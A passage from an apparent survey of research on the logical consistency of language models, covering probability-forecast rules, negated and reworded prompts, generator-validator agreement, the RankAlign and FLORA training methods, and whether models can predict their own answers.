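|---|---|---|---|
| A and "not A" add up to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 | yes |
| Two wordings have equal probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 | yes |
| A is no likelier than what it implies | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 | yes |
| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 | yes |
| "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 | yes |
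| A plus B equals "A and B" plus "A or B" | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 | yes |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 | no |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 | no |
| The same for a chain of three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 | no |
| A equals its weighted average given B and given "not B" | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 | yes |

Less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. Across all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions. The correlation varied widely from rule to rule, and for the negation rule it was positive on one set of questions and negative on the other.

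A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks while knowing nothing about the events. It fails the rule for "B given A" because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have the highest correlations with accuracy, probably because a forecaster cannot pass them just by staying close to 50%.

The correlations do not show that consistency causes accuracy. The study had few forecasters, and some were the same model with and without written reasoning. Better models may also be both more consistent and more accurate. Forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 on news questions.

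Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini by replacing its forecasts with the consistent prices a trader would choose. This reduced violations of the rules they used for the correction but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules.

### Forecasting models in 2025 and 2026

Training a language model on forecasting can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency. They report large improvements on consistency tests for long-term forecasts.

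*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the language models it tested were highly consistent. For example, they rarely gave bitcoin a higher chance of exceeding $220,000 than of exceeding $200,000. Both outcomes belonged to a single forecasting event, so the models probably received them together. That makes consistency easier than when a model answers each question separately.

Language models' forecasts can still be highly inconsistent when related questions are asked separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. Another language model wrote related questions, and GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1, but on questions from prediction markets, GPT-5.1's sums were off by 0.28 (the root mean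 square, which gives large misses extra weight). On questions from sources such as economic databases, they were off by 0.13.

The simplest repair is to move the forecasts to the nearest consistent values. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was right and the repair makes it worse, but the total squared error still falls from 0.040 to 0.025. This kind of repair never increases the total error, but it can make a single forecast less accurate, which matters to someone who needs only that forecast.

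Yuan and colleagues instead trained a language model to read the reasons behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. The table compares it with other methods, with accuracy measured only on the original questions. Negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about totals | Change in violations of rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|
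| Trained model | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The language model without this training removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model improved accuracy the most, though it left some violations. Without the evidence and arguments behind the forecasts, its reduction in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

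## Negated and reworded statements given to large language models

GPT-5.1's probability forecasts for an event and its negation often failed to add up to 1, and BERT-base gave the same answer to most of BECEL's opposite questions. The meaning of such failures depends on how the model was trained. A pretrained model has only learned to predict words in text, so its output partly reflects which words are common. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, and often to reason at length before it answers. If a model contradicts itself after this further training, the contradiction is at least between answers it gave to questions.

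### Birds that cannot fly

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) gave pretrained models fill-in prompts such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". The larger version of BERT filled both blanks with "fly", and gave the word slightly more probability in the negated prompt. It also completed "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog". Kassner and Schütze made 42,867 pairs of prompts by adding negations by hand to the templates and questions in LAMA, a collection of facts in fill-in form.

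The bird example is not typical of BERT. On common-sense prompts like it, BERT-large's first choice was the same with and without the negation in 31% of pairs. Across eight groups of facts, the figure ranged from 0.3% to 54%. For ELMo, an older model, it reached 89% in one group. A low figure does not prove that a model understands negation. BERT-large almost never repeated a birth date when the prompt was negated, but its completions of "not born in" were often nonsensical.

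Kassner and Schütze suspected that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in training text. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad". It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of new ones. When they instead trained it on labeled sentences to classify them as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. Further pretraining focused on negation can still help somewhat. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), it raised a small Llama 3.2 model's accuracy on negated questions from 38% to 45%.

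Newer pretrained models respond to "not", but often too weakly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six models with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared the probabilities of two answers, such as "frog" and "dog" after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The right answer was more probable on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs of prompts, the negation shifted the probabilities towards the right answer. For example, if "frog" is 20 times as likely as "dog" after the positive prompt and twice as likely after the negated one, the model has responded strongly to "not" but still gives the wrong answer.

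Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' later layers, where some components favour words that often occur together. Disabling these components raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

### Correcting for rules that are easy to satisfy

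Richardson and colleagues tested several logical rules on pretrained models. They put facts from two databases into templates and tested whether a model treats a word as a plausible continuation, for instance "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a". A plausible word can have a low raw probability because all the plausible words share a total of 1. If there are 50 of them, the average is 0.02. They therefore multiplied the word's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible words. For a word with a raw probability of 0.02 and an estimate of 50, this gives a probability of about 0.51 that the word counts as plausible.

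Richardson and colleagues then calculate the probability that the model's predictions satisfy a rule. They treat the predictions as independent and add up the probabilities of all the combinations of "yes" and "no" that the rule allows.

Some rules allow nearly every combination. The transitivity rule covers three predictions, two for the steps of a chain and one for its conclusion. Three yes/no predictions have eight combinations, and only one breaks the rule: "yes" to the first two and "no" to the third. Someone who tossed a coin for each prediction would satisfy the rule with probability 7/8, or 0.875. The corrected score measures how much of the remaining distance to 1 the model covers:

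corrected score = (raw score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

A raw score of 0.95 on transitivity becomes (0.95 − 0.875) / 0.125 = 0.6. The negation rule allows only two of four combinations, because exactly one of "is a dog" and "is not a dog" should be plausible. Its chance score is therefore 0.5, and a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.9. A negative score means the model did worse than random guessing.

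The table gives the share of test items with a corrected score above zero, for the smallest and largest model tested in each family:

| Rule | Chance score | Gemma 3, 270M → 12B | Llama 3, 1B → 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 0.875 | 81.0% → 40.4% | 52.7% → 35.2% | 76.4% → 56.4% |
| If it is a dog, it is a mammal | 0.75 | 79.7% → 45.2% | 68.7% → 50.0% | 82.8% → 64.1% |
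| Either "is a dog" or "is not a dog" | 0.5 | 18.5% → 19.2% | 23.1% → 22.7% | 17.2% → 20.9% |
| Either a mammal or a reptile | 0.5 | 48.7% → 54.7% | 64.0% → 60.0% | 58.2% → 65.9% |
| Either in France or in Germany | 0.5 | 18.5% → 23.8% | 31.5% → 16.1% | 9.1% → 12.6% |

The results for places depend heavily on the method used to convert the word probabilities. The largest Gemma model beat chance on 24% of these items with the main method, but on 44% and 59% with two alternatives. The negation results were poor with all three methods.

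The negation rule is doubtful for next-word predictions, because the next word might not end the sentence. "A Golden Retriever is not a dog for a small flat" makes sense, so a model can reasonably predict "dog" after "is not a". Kassner and Schütze's prompts had a full stop after the blank, which rules out such continuations.

### Why larger models scored worse

One test item is "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of", which uses the scientific name of the cat flea. Under the rule, if "flea" is a plausible next word, "insect" must be plausible too.

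| Model | "Flea" | "Insect" | Probability of satisfying the rule | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.19 | −2.21 |

The larger model evidently associates the name with fleas and gives a higher probability to the more specific word. The smaller model gives "flea" little probability, so the rule's condition rarely holds and the model has few chances to break the rule. A model that never predicts a contradiction passes the symmetry test for the same reason.

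The correction for chance does not remove this advantage, because it compares the model only with coin tosses. A model that gives each of the three transitivity predictions a probability of 0.1 breaks the rule with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Its corrected score is 0.93, although it rates every fact as probably false.

Richardson and colleagues also tried a stricter test that required the model to accept every true statement in an item. On transitivity, the share of items above chance was 41% for the smallest Gemma model and 45% for the largest, and it barely differed between the smallest and largest Qwen models. In the Llama family, it still fell with size, from 65% to 51%. Much of the apparent decline with size therefore came from small models that did not accept the premises. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

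### One question in five wordings

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, by Alexander Gu and Alan Chen, tests models that have learned to follow instructions. It contains 350 families of questions made from templates, 50 for each of seven types of reasoning. Each family has a base question and four reformulations. The table illustrates them with an example close to one in the test:

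| Version | Wording | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | If the lamp is on, the room is bright. The lamp is on. Is the room bright? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the room is not bright, the lamp is not on. The lamp is on. Is the room bright? | Yes |
| Double negation | … Is it NOT the case that the room is NOT bright? | Yes |
| Negation flip | … Is the room not bright? | No |
| Passive | … Is the room made bright? | Yes |

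A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five versions correctly. This is as strict as Gardner and colleagues' contrast consistency. If errors were independent, a model that answers 97% of questions correctly would get all five right in only 86% of families.

In April 2026, Gu and Chen ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning setting at "none" and again at "high". They gave it no worked examples. The table shows the share of consistent families:

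| Type of reasoning | What it involves | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | Several negations in one question | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | Tempting but invalid uses of "if" | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | "If", "and", "or" and "not" | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers | "All", "some" and "none" | 92% | 20% |
| Syllogisms | Conclusions from general statements | 94% | 94% |
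| De Morgan's laws | "Not (A or B)" means "neither A nor B" | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-hop inference | Several steps in a row | 100% | 100% |
| All families | | 86.6% | 86.6% |

With reasoning, the model answered nearly all the nested negation questions correctly, but its losses on quantifier questions cancelled all the gains. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, compared with 5 without reasoning, and the test counts all of these answers as wrong. Gu and Chen call this overcautious, but some of the answers could be defensible, depending on the question. In formal logic, "All dragons breathe fire" does not imply that some dragon breathes fire, because there may be no dragons. A model that reasons longer is more likely to detect such a gap.

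The built-in reasoning setting improved the smaller GPT-5.4-mini more overall, raising its score from 60.3% to 85.4%. Instructing the model to think step by step raised its score by only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its passive version correctly in 98.7% of cases, but both the base question and its contrapositive version in only 72.4%. Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes, not changes of wording, cause the inconsistency. But the contrapositive also makes the question harder, because the model can no longer infer q directly from "if p then q" and p. It has to use modus tollens, the form of argument that ChatGPT failed most often in Nakamura and colleagues' attacks. The model may therefore treat the two "if" sentences as equivalent but fail to draw the conclusion from the second.

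### When "is it not" invites a "yes"

Some of the negated questions have two readings. For example, the expected answer to the nested negation "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are ..." is "yes". But in ordinary English, "Is it not the case that…?" usually asks the listener to agree. On that reading, the speaker is suggesting that cats are not mammals, and the right answer is "no".

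Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured how much the wording of a negation affects models' answers. They used templates to generate statements such as "Savir must be at the party" and questions about what follows, such as whether Savir will probably be there. They worded the same negation as both "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?", and did the same with "invalid" and "not valid". The 29 models, which mostly answered with reasoning turned off or low, were right in 52.3% of cases with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid".

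Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 78.1% to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Guessing would give about 50%, so these models were not answering at random. Reading the "not" questions as requests for agreement reverses all the correct answers and raises the two models' scores to about 82% and 79%, so they may have understood the questions as most people would.

This explanation does not cover the weaker models, many of which tended to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no", and kept the lower figure. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0% on this measure, and random guessing scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. The bias also appeared in questions without negation.

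### Repeating an answer after "not"

An open question avoids the problem of what "yes" means. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?", which any other city answers correctly. They took their questions from six existing collections:

- PopQA and RippleEdits, about facts
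- PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, which require reasoning about invented worlds
- GQA and PTR, about images

A program negated each question in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then checked the grammar and meaning of the results and rejected 17%, which left 105,048 pairs. Most of the rejected questions used "never", which can change the meaning. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" seems to be about all of history.

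GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the tested models' answers in three steps:

1. Is the answer to the original question correct?
2. If so, does the model give the same answer to the negated question?
3. If it gives a different answer, is it the right kind of thing, such as a city?

Each step includes only the cases that remain after the one before. Three people judged a sample of the answers, and the majority agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna in 96% of decisions. All the tested models had learned to follow instructions:

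| Model | Original answer correct | Same answer after negation | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B (text only) | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3, 7B (text only) | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
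| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

When the question was negated, the models repeated their correct answer in 37% to 71% of cases, which amounts to answering that New Delhi both is and is not the capital of India. The true share of wrong answers is probably higher, because the third step doesn't check whether a new answer is correct. If someone is both a singer and an actor, a model could change "singer" to "actor" when asked what the person's occupation is not, and the error would not be counted.

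The models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, even though knowing an answer should make it easier to avoid. They also tended to favour particular replacements, such as "Paris" for a capital city, and were more likely to repeat the original answer when it was the favoured replacement. Yoon and colleagues conclude from the models' internal activity that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, but that the models do not reliably check that the two differ.

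Training can exploit this weakness instead of fixing it. After ordinary training on negated PopQA questions, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model changed its answer in 97% of cases, up from 58%. But a single answer now made up about 92% of its replies within each question category. When the original answer was already this most common answer, the model changed it less often than before training (19% against 34%). Yoon and colleagues developed another method that requires a larger shift when the model is more confident. It also reached 97% on PopQA but kept most of the variety in the answers, and it raised the rate on the other five collections from 47% to 85%.

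### From templates to ordinary language

Templates let researchers change one part of a question and keep the rest fixed, so they can see which change affects the answer. Hasan and colleagues found that replacing "party" with "meeting" or another event changed a model's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, far less than switching between "not correct" and "incorrect". The two effects would be hard to separate in questions collected from users.

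The overall percentages are less informative, because they depend on how many questions of each type the researchers include. GPT-5.4's overall consistency was the same with and without reasoning only because each type made up a seventh of the test. Without the quantifier questions, the scores would have been 97.7% with reasoning and 85.7% without. People rarely stack three negations in one question, so the 50% for nested negation is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.4 contradicts itself in conversation. It also comes from only 50 families, so its margin of error is about 14 points. Even that margin assumes the families are independent, but a model that misreads one template will fail on many of them at once.

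Questions made from templates can also lack a purpose. People usually deny something that a listener might believe, as in "A whale is not a fish". They have little reason to ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a reader might assume that the "not" was a typing error. A model that answers "Madrid" may also be treating the "not" as an error, though a typing error is a less plausible explanation for "by no means". Context can make a negation more natural. Zhou and colleagues cite two later studies that qualified Kassner and Schütze's result, in which some models similar to BERT responded to negation when the prompt gave enough context.

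## Checking a model against its own outputs

Most of the tests so far use supplied inputs. Others check whether a model's later answers fit something it wrote earlier, such as the answer to a sum. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) defined two such tests in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. They use "self-consistency" to mean that prompts with the same meaning should get answers with the same meaning.

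- Hypothetical consistency means that a model correctly predicts what it would say. If it names "Everything Everywhere All At Once" as the best movie of 2022, it should name the same film when someone asks what its response to that question would be.
- Compositional consistency means that a model's final answer stays the same when its own answer to one step replaces that step. The model should give the same running time for "the best movie of 2022" and for "Everything Everywhere All At Once".

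### Replacing a step with the model's own answer

Chen and colleagues tested compositional consistency with sums such as (2 × 3) + (6 / 2). They asked the model for 2 × 3, for 6 / 2 and for the whole sum. If it answered 6 and 3 for the parts, they replaced each part in turn with its answer, which gave two new sums, 6 + (6 / 2) and (2 × 3) + 3. A compositionally consistent model gives each new sum the same answer it gave the original.

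The score also requires the answer to the part to be correct. The table shows how this works when the model's answer to 2 × 3 goes back into the sum:

| Answer to 2 × 3 | Answer to the original sum | Answer to the new sum | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Consistent |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | Consistent |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | Inconsistent |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | Inconsistent |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | Neither |

In the fourth row, the answers are consistent, since they all follow from the false premise that 2 × 3 is 5, but the model still fails. In the last row, the model's answers contradict each other, but the case does not count. The score therefore mixes accuracy with consistency. This made little difference for arithmetic, where in 90% of the inconsistencies the model answered the part correctly but its final answers did not match.

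The 400 sums in the test were much harder than the example, with up to five levels of brackets and numbers from 1 to 999, and the models had to answer without showing any working. OpenAI's GPT-4 and davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, did best, but both were consistent less than 50% of the time. Replacing a part with its value makes a sum easier, so a model can get the new sum right after getting the original wrong. Models that gave more correct answers were also more consistent. The low scores are therefore probably due more to the difficulty of the arithmetic than to a separate problem with consistency. The experiments ended in June 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

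The second task used GeoQuery, a collection of questions about US geography that the model had to translate into a formal query language. A model passed if it translated a phrase such as "city with the most population" correctly and used the same translation when it translated the full question. The best models passed less than 65% of the time. The correctness requirement mattered more here, because about 41% of the failures came from a wrong translation of the phrase.

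A newer test drops that requirement. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models assess whether flaws in the design of a medical trial could have distorted its results. They used a procedure from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, in which assessors answer 22 questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Fixed rules turn the answers into a risk level ("low", "some concerns" or "high") for each of five areas, and the worst of the five normally becomes the overall level.

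Because the rules are fixed, a program can derive a verdict from a model's own answers and compare it with the verdict the model gives directly, without an expert's label. The table shows results for six of the ten models on 626 assessments. The first column of figures covers questions that a model should mark "not applicable" unless certain earlier answers make them relevant.

| Model | Conditional questions | Verdict on an area fits own answers | Overall verdict fits worst area | Everything fits |
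|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the low figures in the last column to small errors that build up over many steps. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, most of the drop comes from one area, departures from the planned treatment. Its verdicts there were consistent with its own answers in only 58.5% of cases, compared with 88% to 99% in the other four areas. If the five areas were independent, all five verdicts would be consistent in 47% of assessments, almost exactly the reported 46.8%. Without the weak area, the same calculation gives 81%.

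Huang and colleagues also report that enforcing the rules improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model, which suggests that when there was a mismatch, the direct verdict was often wrong.

### Writing an answer and then judging it

One can also show a model its own answer and ask whether that answer is correct. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked "what is 7+8?" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) calls agreement between the two responses generator-validator consistency. The generator and the validator are the same model with different prompts.

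The simplest score is the share of its own answers that a model judges correct. A model that calls every answer correct would score 100% without reading any of them. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues fixed this in two ways:

- For some tasks, they ask at random for either a correct or an incorrect answer. The model should then judge the first kind true and the second kind false.
- For other tasks, the model chooses between two texts in random order. When the task is to make a sentence funnier, for instance, the model should pick its own version as the funnier one.

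A model that always answers "true", or always picks the first text, now scores about 50%. The table shows the results from June 2023. Alpaca-30B, an open model, was much weaker than the others.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 67.7% | 75.6% | 84.4% | 53.9% |
| Changing one number to give an equation a new result | 66.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 50.2% |
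| Staying in character when the task conflicts with it | 79.6% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 49.0% |
| Trivia questions | 89.6% | 95.3% | 86.9% | 79.9% |
| Rewriting a text in a given style | 92.6% | 94.3% | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Replying harmlessly to harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6% |
| Average | 79.1% | 75.8% | 77.0% | 59.9% |

The GPT models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply every time, even when the prompt asked for a harmful answer.

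A failure in this test is not always a contradiction. In one example, a model had to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate for gun control. It wrote that the right to bear arms is critical. When asked who was more likely to have written this, it chose an advocate for the Second Amendment. That judgement is correct, and the model's earlier mistake was failing to stay in character. Similarly, if a model is asked for an incorrect answer, gives a correct one by accident, and then judges it to be correct, the test counts the model as inconsistent.

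Li, Shrivastava and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on its own responses, keeping only those where the answer and the judgement agreed, and repeated the process with the improved model. People don't need to supply correct answers for this. Average consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round and 94.1% after three. The starting figure is higher than the 59.9% in the table because the model now reasoned step by step on two of the tasks. The gain came from removing the disagreements, since training on all the responses left consistency at 63.4%.

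Agreement may be a sign that an answer is right, and accuracy did improve on several tasks. But consistency can also rise without accuracy, as it did on the equation task:

| Equation task | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 71.2% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy of answers | 44.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy of judgements | 97.0% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |

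After the third round, the model was almost perfectly consistent and its judgements were 96% accurate, yet more than half its answers were wrong. The prompts may explain why. The task is to change exactly one number in an equation so that it has a different result, for example changing 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the result is 52. But the model is prompted to judge only whether the new equation is true, so it can change two numbers, against the instructions, and still pass its own check.

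### Comparing all the candidate answers

Generator-validator consistency covers only the answers a model writes. Models also judge texts that they would be unlikely to write, for example when they grade another model's work. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares two scores for every candidate answer to a question, including incorrect ones. One score is based on the probability that the model writes the answer, and the other on the probability that it says "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The measure of consistency is the correlation between the two scores.

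The scores can differ. Google's small model Gemma 2 2B gave "fruit" as its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

On a test about categories of things, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76. Much of this arises because both scores tend to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The correlation was 0.55 among correct answers alone and 0.45 among incorrect ones.

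RankAlign, the training method in the paper, takes two question-and-answer pairs and trains the model to rank them the same way in both roles. Let y₁ be the probability of "yes" for the answer that the model is more likely to write, and y₂ the probability of "yes" for the other. In its simplest form, the loss is:

−log(y₁ / (y₁ + y₂))

If y₁ is 0.6 and y₂ is 0.9, the judgements are in the wrong order and the loss is 0.92. Swapping the values lowers the loss to 0.51. The required order depends on how likely the model is to write each answer, so a correct answer that the model rarely writes can end up with a lower "yes" score.

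RankAlign raised the correlation by 0.32 on average. For Gemma on the category test, it rose from 0.76 to 0.94 with little change in accuracy. On trivia questions, the correlation among correct answers rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the model became much less accurate. It accepted 63.7% of the correct answers before the training and only 39.8% afterwards. It also became less likely to write them. Their mean reciprocal rank (1 if the correct answer is always the most likely one, 0.5 if it is always second) fell from 0.53 to 0.10. The two Llama models in the study largely kept their ability to produce correct answers.

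A deeper problem with the measure is that a model's two scores can differ without any inconsistency. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the request to name a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, so a good judge should accept both, but a model need not name oganesson as often as helium.

Their solution compares how often a model gives an answer when asked for a correct one and when asked for an incorrect one. Imagine a speaker who never gives an answer of the wrong kind on purpose. Let v be the speaker's probability that an answer is correct. Let s be the chance of choosing that answer, out of all the correct ones, if the speaker believes it is correct, and s′ the chance of choosing it as an incorrect answer if the speaker believes it is incorrect. Then:

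probability of giving it as a correct answer: g = v × s

probability of giving it as an incorrect answer: g′ = (1 − v) × s′

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives:

v / (1 − v) = (g / g′) × (s′ / s)

Suppose the speaker is 90% sure that each gas is correct, and that s and s′ are both 0.3 for helium and 0.001 for oganesson. Then g is 0.27 for helium and 0.0009 for oganesson, a factor of 300 apart. But g′ is 0.03 for helium and 0.0001 for oganesson, so g / g′ is 9 for both. This matches the odds of 0.9 to 0.1. Dividing by g′ removes the effect of how common the word is.

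Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues assume that s′ / s is close to 1, and acknowledge that this is hard to check. For ranking, it would be enough for s′ / s to be similar for all answers to the same question, whatever its value, because their method compares only those answers with each other.

The training method, FLORA, teaches the model to rank answers by the corrected writing score in the same order as its judgements. RankAlign mainly does the reverse, adjusting the judgements to fit the writing probabilities. FLORA also uses some answers with known labels. One version of FLORA estimates g′ by asking the model for an incorrect answer, while the other replaces g′ with the probability of the answer's text without any question.

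The correction helps even without training. On a test of category membership, the first version raised the chance that one of Gemma 2 9B's correct answers scored above an incorrect one from 66.9% to 81.2%, and raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.48. Results on programming tasks were mixed. For Gemma 4 31B, the second version raised that chance from 65.7% to 72.9% but lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22.

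The next table compares the two training methods, using the second version of FLORA. Each cell gives the chance that a correct answer scores above an incorrect one, followed by the correlation. All results, including those before training, use the corrected scores.

| Task and model | Before training | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2%, 0.36 | 74.9%, 0.30 | 85.1%, 0.63 |
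| Following instructions, Qwen3.5 9B | 69.3%, 0.22 | 75.4%, 0.33 | 79.6%, 0.43 |
| Programming, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9%, 0.22 | 86.9%, 0.41 | 92.2%, 0.67 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5 9B | 65.7%, 0.30 | 90.2%, 0.70 | 83.2%, 0.59 |
| Members of categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2%, 0.48 | 91.6%, 0.75 | 92.5%, 0.74 |
| Members of categories, Qwen3.5 9B | 73.5%, 0.43 | 88.2%, 0.70 | 87.3%, 0.69 |

FLORA did clearly better on instructions, and on programming with the larger model, two tasks where correct answers are long and vary widely in probability. The models' judgements did not become less accurate. Some of the gain may come from the labelled answers, since ordinary training on labelled answers alone reached 94.1% on programming with Qwen, more than either method. The instruction test had only 20 prompts. Other models wrote many of the candidate answers, so a better ranking of these does not prove that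 the trained model writes better answers itself, and Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### Whether models can predict their own answers

Chen and colleagues tested hypothetical consistency by giving models the start of a text and asking which of five continuations they would write. The options were the model's own continuation, those of three other models, and the one from the original text. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On Wikipedia text, davinci-003 chose its own continuation 26% to 31% of the time, depending on the length of the options. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on everyday dialogues when the options were six words long, but only 18% to 27% on Wikipedia.

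Even a high score would not prove that a model can predict how it would respond. The other models in GPT-4's test were much weaker, so GPT-4 could have done well by picking the best-written option.

Later studies address this problem by testing whether a model predicts its own answers better than another model does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes one such experiment from *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. The models predicted their own responses better than other models trained on the same facts did. This suggests that they used some information about themselves that the other models lacked, but they needed special training to predict their responses well.

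Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar advantage without such training. Across four kinds of task, models were generally better at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them. In one test, a model had to predict a particular word among the first ten of its answer, without reasoning first. Llama 3.3 70B was right 60.4% of the time, GPT-4o 55.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 42.6%.

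Naphade and colleagues also gave models ethical dilemmas with two options. When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when it had to choose immediately. The researchers conclude that the model has access to its later decisions. But asking a model for a prediction may just make it consider the dilemma more carefully, and they suggest something similar after examining another model's internal activity.

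Predicting the effect of a change to a prompt seems to be harder. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school-level maths problem whose answer is 623, and both solved it. When they added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. Yet when shown both prompts, each model predicted that the change would not affect its answer.

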